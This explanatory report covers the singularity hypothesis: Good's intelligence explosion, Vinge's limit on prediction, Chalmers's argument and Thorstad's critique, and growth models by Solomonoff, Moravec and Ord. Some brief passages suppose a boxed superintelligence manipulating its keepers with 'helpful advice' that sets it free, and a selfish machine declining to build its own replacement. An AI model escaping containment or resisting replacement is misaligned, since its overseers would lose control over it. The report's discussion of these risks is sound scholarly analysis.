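# The singularity hypothesis: self-improving AI and human intelligence

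## What is meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, when minds far more capable than any human's take over the work of invention and life changes beyond what people today would recognise. In most versions those minds are machines. The reasoning behind the idea, called the singularity hypothesis, is that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better again, and ability would soon far exceed the human level. Writers on the subject use *superintelligence* for a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and *recursive self-improvement* for the process in which AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI, whether or not this leads to explosive progress.

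For decades the idea circulated mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted this and suspected that academics had stayed away because the subject seemed speculative. Academics have since begun to take the idea seriously. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call on governments to start preparing now. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

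### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Chalmers cites a useful 2007 classification by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, who linked each meaning to one man.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", in which better machines design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, claimed that once minds greater than ours shape events, humans can no longer predict what comes next. Yudkowsky calls this the "event horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, which no light from inside can cross. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, claimed that technology has been accelerating along a fairly regular curve over the long run of history and will continue along it past the human level.

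None of these strictly implies another. Good's explosion comes closest to implying Vinge's limit, because the minds in charge would think of things no human would. But this also requires that nobody can foresee what a much cleverer mind will do, which is only partly true. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can still foresee who will win. Conversely, one superhuman mind that never built a successor might be enough for Vinge's limit, without any explosion.

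Kurzweil's accelerating progress does not entail an intelligence explosion or Vinge's limit on prediction. Humans could sustain the acceleration with better tools. Extending the curve past the arrival of superhuman minds is also hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that forecasts fail after that point. An intelligence explosion, in turn, does not require a long period of acceleration beforehand. It could begin after decades of slow work, once somebody finds the missing method.

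In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that humanity was now in the singularity, but he described the transition as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His claim is close to Kurzweil's, and it could be true even if no intelligence explosion is under way.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial article about his friend. He recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing the way people live. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

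The recollection is a single sentence, immediately after von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. It makes no mention of thinking machines and leaves unclear which of the two friends chose the word. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so there is no natural value to assign it at the point itself. Both men were mathematicians and would have known this, but it is unknown whether either meant the term so precisely.

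Vinge gave the word its present sense, first in a short magazine piece of 1983 and then in an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge superhuman intellect was the whole point, and he listed four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than humans;
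- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on improvements in hardware, which had been steady for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar dates because a colleague had teased him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "in thirty years" for thirty years. He grouped networks and interfaces together as *intelligence amplification*, and thought this was very likely easier than pure AI because it builds on minds that already work. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence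 test.

He argued for the limit on prediction by analogy. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run through "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He also distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind like ours running faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. We could not forecast what a faster human mind would do, but its thoughts would still be of a kind we could follow afterwards, so only strong superhumanity gives reason to expect a future that humans could not understand at all.

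Vinge did not treat the limit as absolute. Later in the same essay he describes the world after the singularity, where minds exchange thoughts at enormous bandwidth and parts of selves can be copied and merged. So his claim is better taken to mean that forecasts become sharply less reliable past that point, not that they become impossible.

Vinge was also sure that nobody could stop the process. He argued that every advance in automation gives such a military or commercial advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Locking the machine up would not work either, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. But he also described what would happen if his prediction was wrong. If the brain's computing power turned out to be far greater than most people supposed, or if machine minds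 were impossible in principle, there would be some very powerful machines but none with a mind. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

### The shapes of growth

Much of the argument about the singularity depends on the shape of a growth curve. Growth is *linear* when a quantity rises by the same amount each year, *exponential* when it rises by the same percentage, and *super-exponential* when the percentage keeps rising. Some super-exponential curves reach infinity at a definite date, called a *mathematical singularity*, while others stay finite forever. All four quantities in the table start at 1.

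| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Super-exponential, always finite: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 ... | Super-exponential with a mathematical singularity: 6 ÷ (6 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | infinite |

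For the first five years, the last column does not exceed the linear one. But its doubling time keeps halving, from three years to eighteen months to nine. The value reaches 60 five weeks before the end and 600 with less than four days to go. Slow progress so far therefore does not rule out a curve of this kind, but it is not evidence for one either, because several different curves can fit the same data over a short period.

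The shape of growth depends on how strongly the level already reached affects the speed of further progress. Suppose the level *x* rises each year at the rate *c* · *x*ᵖ, where *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which yearly progress rises when the level rises by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible futures of AI by this exponent, holding human labour and other outside inputs constant. If *p* is below 1, percentage growth falls and progress fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the result is *self-sustaining acceleration*, the paper's term for AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in those outside inputs.

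In the table's last column, the elasticity *p* is 2. Any constant *p* above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, but *p* can vary. In the always-finite column, it falls back towards 1 as the numbers rise, so growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

In a famous example from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's *Doomsday* fitted a curve of the last type to estimates of world population over some two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's 115th birthday, but the fit was serious, and for a while it was more accurate than many professional projections. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population began to fall behind the curve only around 1993, partly because birth rates had dropped. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that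 the economist Javier Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics. He argues that the mistake was to treat a temporary phase of demographic history as a permanent law.

When a fitted curve has a mathematical singularity, its value goes to infinity at a particular date. This happened with a curve fitted to human population, though nobody expected an infinite number of people. The model must fail by that date at the latest, and some limit that it leaves out will normally have taken hold well before then.

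### What counts as an explosion

The same gap between a model and the world causes confusion in the current literature about the term "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A reader who missed the difference could think the two groups disagree, when they are describing different events.

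In 2010, Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity": a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable results), a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense (Good's recursive mechanism, with or without infinity). He also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which machines only get faster. In principle, either could happen without the other. The strict sense is weak as a forecast because, as Chalmers points out, no such process could continue forever under the accepted laws of physics.

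In the rest of this report, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning Chan and colleagues give it, because their definition is stated in months and years, which can be checked. "Singularity" means the break in human history that such an explosion might cause, and "mathematical singularity" means a point where a curve goes to infinity.

Even the finite sense requires a way to measure how far ability has risen, but intelligence has no agreed scale. Researchers dispute whether it is one general capacity or many separate ones, and abilities that occur together in humans may not do so in machines. Chalmers also notes that any measure can be rescaled, for instance by taking logarithms, so the same series of machines can show explosive growth in intelligence on one scale but not on another.

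### Four outcomes for humans

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people if machines far surpass human intelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

The possible outcomes for humans include extinction, isolation and inferiority. In isolation, humans live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one of the two has moved into a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this as a kind of cultural and technological retreat. In inferiority, humans share a world with the machines as lesser beings. Chalmers doubts this would work, because the machines would run so much faster, and thinks it would take away much of the significance of human lives even if the machines cared above all about our happiness. Vinge was gloomier. He asked readers to think of the various ways people treat animals, and judged that physical extinction might not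 be the most frightening possibility.

Chalmers prefers integration, in which humans would become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by having a computer take over the brain's work (*uploading*). He expects that anyone who wanted to keep pace with the machines in the long run would probably have to give up the biological brain altogether, perhaps piece by piece. He discusses at length whether the resulting system would still be the same person, and does not regard the question as settled.

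## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine and David Chalmers's argument

All four of those outcomes presuppose that machines will far surpass human intelligence. The classic argument that they will takes up one paragraph of an article by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which writers date to 1965 or 1966, Good (1966) defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His reasoning has four steps:

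1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention humans need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the proviso, and Chalmers also ended his 2010 quotation just before it. Good expected humans to ask the machine how to control it, rather than work this out themselves. But a machine that answers honestly is already under control to some degree, so Good assumes part of the control he hopes to gain by asking.

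In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Despite the danger, he wanted an ultraintelligent machine soon, and his later article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

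### The hidden premise

Good's definition directly implies that the machine's designs would be better than human designs. Chalmers explains why they would also be better than the machine itself. Humans designed the first such machine, so it can be no better than the best machine humans can design. Because it is a better designer than humans, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each later machine.

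Good's argument works only as long as there is something better to design. In noughts and crosses, for example, no programmer, however clever, can write a program that beats perfect play. Even an endless series of better machines might not get very far, because the argument doesn't establish how much better each one is. An explosion also requires a premise that Good never states, that a better designer makes a proportionally better design.

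In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers recalls that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley parodied Good's argument by applying it to teaching. If we trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is part of teaching, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Chalmers allows that AI design may differ from teaching in these respects. But the two arguments have the same form, so the difference would have to come from facts about AI design.

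### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's own version spells out what Good left implicit. He uses *AI* in a narrow sense, for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI, before long.
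2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost empty. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

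Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. If people learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the result will be AI. The philosopher John Searle objects that a simulated brain might have no mind at all. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use those processes too. Others think the brain depends on something nonphysical that no machine could replace. Chalmers sees little evidence for that view but does not consider the matter closed.

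His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the objection that our own existence tells us little about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, any beings who wondered about it would live on such a planet. The independent evolution of intelligence in other animals, such as octopuses, is better evidence, because our existence did not depend on it. Chalmers agreed with much of their analysis. In 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rested the first premise mainly on brain emulation.

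Chalmers bases the second premise on what he calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since people keep finding better programs and learning algorithms. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered that the method doesn't have to, because a small extension is enough to get from human level to slightly above it.

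Brain emulation best supports Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. It gives the least support to his second, that human-level AI will lead to more intelligent AI, because a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. Chalmers admits this and suggests that emulated researchers on fast hardware would soon find an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption. If human-level AI comes from machine learning instead, this assumption is unnecessary and the abstract argument from the brain matters less.

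### The proportionality thesis

The third premise, that the explosion will occur, depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers's formal version of the argument requires that humans can build something more capable than themselves. It also requires that if one system is more capable than another by some ratio, such as 1.1, the best system it can build is better than the best the other can build by at least that ratio. Suppose human ability is 100 and the best machine humans can build scores 110. That machine is 1.1 times as capable as its makers, so the best machine it can build scores at least 1.1 × 110, or 121, the next at least 133, and so on. Without the first condition, the same rule can produce a decline. If the best machine humans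 could build scored 90, the best machine it could build would score at most 81, and the next at most 73.

Chalmers illustrates how the thesis could fail with gains of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. The table compares this pattern with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly.

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time: 10%, 5%, 2.5% ... | Gain is 10% divided by the generation number: 10%, 5%, 3.3% ... |
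|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 | 145.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

With steady gains, ability reaches a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation. With halving gains, each machine is better than the one before it, but none gets more than about a fifth above the human level. In the last column, ability has no upper limit, but reaching a hundred times the human level would take about 60 billion billion generations. So it is not enough to show that improvement can go on forever.

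Chalmers also points out that the thesis need only hold for some class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because they require every machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. He is right logically, but the definitions cannot guarantee that anyone will be able to build such a series, and Chalmers accepts that this is the real point of disagreement.

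The table counts generations but doesn't show how long each one takes. At one generation a year, gains of 10 percent per generation would produce a hundredfold increase in 49 years. That would satisfy Chalmers's "within decades", but it would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. If each generation also took 10 percent longer than the one before, the same 49 generations would take more than a thousand years. Chalmers therefore adds a separate assumption, that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The speed of an explosion depends on this assumption as much as on proportionality.

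Chalmers also answers people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. His argument works with any ability that amplifies itself. Programming might be one, since better programmers may be able to write systems that program better still. Some other ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, must then rise as programming ability rises. It need not rise as fast, as long as a large increase in programming ability always brings some increase in reasoning.

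### What could stop an explosion

Chalmers sorts the ways in which all this could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

*Structural obstacles* are reasons why no ability amplifies itself. Human intelligence might already be close to the highest possible, humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink as in the halving column of the table. Chalmers thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just below the limit, but he takes diminishing returns more seriously. Machines could also get stuck at a design that no small change improves. He answers that a designer can also identify a promising design that is quite different from the current one and move directly to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

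*Correlation obstacles* arise when an ability does explode but little else improves with it. Programs might become far better at writing programs without getting any better at making peace or curing diseases. Chalmers replies that a system lacking an ability may still be able to build another system that has it. He thinks this is more plausible for scientific skill than for happiness, and leaves open how far such correlations extend.

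*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters. War or a shortage of energy could interrupt the process, but Chalmers considers a lack of will the most likely obstacle of all. Governments might ban the research, or the machines might not want successors. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the American government would not impose one because a foreign power might develop the machines first, which is much the same reason Vinge gave.

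In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. By his count, about four of the commentators wholeheartedly expected a singularity, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected the idea. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a fundamentally more powerful class. Chalmers replied that this would not matter even if true, because a mouse and Einstein could both belong to the same class, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of it. The economist Robin Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence test scores already rise by about three points per decade. Chalmers pointed out that at this rate scores would rise only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the difference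 between a mouse and a human.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend on it. One commentator had at least touched on it. According to Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Chalmers's reply to Aleksander concerns other matters, chiefly whether designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds. (He thinks they would not, since evolution and machine learning can take a different route.)

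Chalmers offered a fallback in case the proportionality thesis fails. Suppose machines stop just above the intelligence of the best humans but run far faster and in large numbers. A system that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be so far beyond us that the practical result would be close to a singularity. This version of the argument depends much less on the proportionality thesis but more on hardware.

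### Thorstad's five doubts about growth

Chalmers had hoped for a sustained attack on the proportionality thesis, and one came twelve years later in a working paper by Thorstad (2022). In the published version, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He had called these growth assumptions scientifically implausible in the working paper, but in the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker charge and easier to defend.

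Thorstad first argues that accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. This is fair against Bostrom, in whose model intelligence approaches infinity after eighteen months. It is less fair against Chalmers, because on his account steady growth of 10 percent a year could produce superintelligence within decades. Long exponential growth also has precedents. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 25 doublings in fifty years. Transistor counts don't measure intelligence, but they show that steady exponential growth through many orders of magnitude is possible in at least some technologies.

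Other philosophers have since defended more modest versions of the hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, distinguish a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could soon bring changes that matter for safety. Neither paper refutes Thorstad, but they show that many of the fears about the singularity would still apply even if he were right about the strong version.

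Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in drug development, farming and chip design. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines does not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Even a small rate of diminishing returns, compounded over many cycles, would greatly slow progress.

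The effect of diminishing returns depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose each generation's percentage gain is 1 percent smaller than the last: 10 percent, then 9.9, then 9.8. Ability still approaches a ceiling, but the ceiling is about 17,000 times the human level, and it takes about 65 generations to reach a hundredfold increase instead of 49. Diminishing returns can therefore be permanent without preventing superintelligence. Thorstad would need to show that returns diminish quickly in AI, and the examples from other industries do not establish this.

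Adding researchers could also compensate for problems getting harder, and machines are easy to copy. In an online discussion of their paper, Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a talented researcher called Ava and a machine that duplicates her. He expects many copies of Ava to add roughly as much as the same number of newly hired engineers, because the copies can retrain and because a laboratory that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different people. Copies would do well on work that splits into many separate tasks, but less well where progress depends on somebody having a different idea.

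Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast. Better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad does not expect anyone to make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. The arithmetic is correct, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one, which many people would call an explosion. A clever designer may also find a process that avoids the slow part. Thorstad first writes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, which his argument supports, but in his summary he writes that it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, which his argument does not support.

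Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into the same space produces more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that there are such limits, but Thorstad gives no reason to think that they lie anywhere near the human level. His examples suggest that one way of improving hardware is running out. That may well slow progress for a time, especially if progress depends on ever faster machines, as it does in Chalmers's fallback.

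The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. If intelligence had grown as fast as the number of transistors, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, and Thorstad doubts that such a claim means anything.

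But these results depend on the choice of scale, as Chalmers warned of any measure of intelligence. In chess, a lead of 400 points in Elo rating means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises by the same amount every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Nobody has shown whether odds or ratings are the better measure of intelligence, so neither this growth in odds nor Thorstad's linear trends can settle whether intelligence grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI systems adds to the ability to make the next one, which chess ratings do not measure.

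### The defences by Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad's criticism is stronger when he examines the evidence that defenders of the intelligence explosion have offered. Chalmers supports proportionality mainly by comparing Turing with an average human. He wrote that the difference between them is relatively small, but that Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance.

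Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it cannot show that the pattern would continue through dozens of generations. He also objects that intelligence is being conflated with design skill. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. If the comparison is between design skills, it is not obvious that the difference was small, or that Turing's machines had any design skill.

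Chalmers's best reply is that his argument needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems and for a hundred generations or fewer. This answers the objection that he assumes endless growth, but it does not support the thesis over those generations. Chalmers says that he has no knockdown argument, and the Turing example is far from one.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defends the hypothesis by modelling AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He gives several reasons why the difficulty might stay low. For example, programmers could simplify the software after the first brain emulation, and an AI could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such things would help but sees no reason why they should lead all the way to superintelligence. Humanity has had the Library of Congress for a long time,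 he notes, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that we might be a single insight away from superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this merely restates the hope of reaching it.

His strongest objection is that the research effort behind chips rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom gets growth that runs to infinity by assuming that computing capacity has doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, so his argument needs progress to get easier when it was getting harder. There is no good reply to this for chips. Defenders can still argue that software is different, or that machines would supply the growing effort themselves, but they need separate evidence for either claim. Still, nobody can exclude the possibility of Bostrom's missing insight. In 2012 Chalmers argued that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century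 would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. This is a reason to do research and prepare, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen.

### Logic and empirical bets

Chalmers's argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises must accept its conclusion. Some of the smaller steps are also true by definition. If people have a method that is easy to extend, and extending it produces a more intelligent system, they can build that system. If each machine in a series is at least 1.1 times as capable as the last, the series will eventually pass any given level of capability.

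The rest of the argument is empirical, and some parts are much better supported than others. Most of biology supports the claim that the brain is a physical machine. It is also reasonable to expect that people can build something more intelligent than themselves, since it would be odd if the human level were the highest attainable. The proportionality thesis is far more doubtful. Chalmers supports it with one anecdote, and Thorstad argues against it by analogy with other industries. A direct test would measure how much each AI system adds to the work of the people who build the next one, and whether that contribution grows, holds steady or shrinks over successive systems. The time between generations would still need separate evidence, because the same proportional gains could take months or centuries.

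## Ever-faster computers: the models of Solomonoff and Kurzweil

Some of the earliest models of an intelligence explosion address this question of time. They track the speed and price of computers, which people can measure, rather than intelligence. Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of machine learning, published one in 1985. Its main idea is that machines that do research on computers will speed up their own improvement.

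### Solomonoff's equations

When Solomonoff wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every four years. He credited this to at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. He reasoned that an equally large community of artificial researchers would double this workforce, so the price would then halve every two years.

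Solomonoff's model has two equations. In them, *c* is the size of the research community, humans and machines together, and *x* is the computing power that one dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and *A* is a constant.

- d*c*/d*t* = *R* · *x*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* · *c*

In the first equation, the community grows by the money spent times what the money buys. In the second, the percentage growth of *x* is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that humans working alone would double *x* every four years.

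At any positive level of spending, the community becomes infinite at a definite date. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists combined, and Solomonoff puts the date 4.6 years away. With a tenth of the money it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth it is 21.5 years away. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only 17 years because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

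Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that date. He settled for hundredfold growth of the research community within the eleven years of the middle case, and compared the effect to receiving a century's inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, in a single year. He thought the weak point was the assumption that prices would keep falling. They had fallen until then only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

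His timetable also depended on guesses about the brain. He estimated that the hardware for one human-level machine cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to $100 million in about 2025, and the eleven years would start then if the software existed. He was much less sure about the software, and thought a general theory of problem solving might take one to fifty years.

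### How much faster each generation must be

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells the model in a simpler form of his own. He imagines AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years.

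The series assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of research, although chips have needed more and more research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how far this assumption could be weakened. He began with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Speed grows exponentially while humans do the research at a steady pace, but the model produces a mathematical singularity once computers do it.

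Moravec considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and nothing becomes infinite. To his surprise, the mathematical singularity returns if computing power rises with the square of knowledge.

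Four years later, Moravec (2003) located the border more exactly in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He found that when the level *x* rises at the rate *x*ᵖ, an exponent just above 1 still produces a mathematical singularity, but a later one. If *x* starts at 1, it becomes infinite at time 1 when *p* is 2, and at time 100 when *p* is 1.01. But if *x* rises at the rate *x* · (1 + log *x*), it follows a *double exponential*, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, so *x* grows enormously fast but is finite at every date.

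The border is easier to picture in generations of machines. Suppose the first generation needs two years to build its successor, and every later one has to do the same amount of work. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first, and the hundredth a hundred times, the first ten steps take about six years, the first hundred about ten, and the first thousand about fifteen, and the total grows without limit. If the tenth generation is instead a hundred times as fast, and the hundredth ten thousand times, all the steps together take less than three years and four months. The threshold for a finite total lies between these two cases, very close to the slower one. A steady series of doublings easily meets Moravec's condition, which is much weaker.

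In all these models, faster computers count as progress. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), one of the replies to Chalmers, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. If a whole society of simulated minds and its simulated surroundings ran faster and faster together, its members would notice no change in themselves and would only see the outside world slow down. People outside would get the same results sooner.

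Speed also helps little with the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. A researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a human would wait the equivalent of three thousand years for a chip factory that takes three years to build. Solomonoff's artificial researchers would need such factories, so finding a way around them could matter more to the series than thinking faster.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

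Ray Kurzweil thinks technology has always accelerated, and his explanation of why computers speed up does not require machines that do research. His *law of accelerating returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) rests on two kinds of feedback. People use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so each stage takes less time. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the percentage rate of growth rises too.

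Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an *S-curve*, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off as the technology reaches its limits. He argues that by then the pressure to find a replacement has grown, and a new technology begins its own S-curve from a higher level. Joined end to end, the S-curves look like one smooth exponential.

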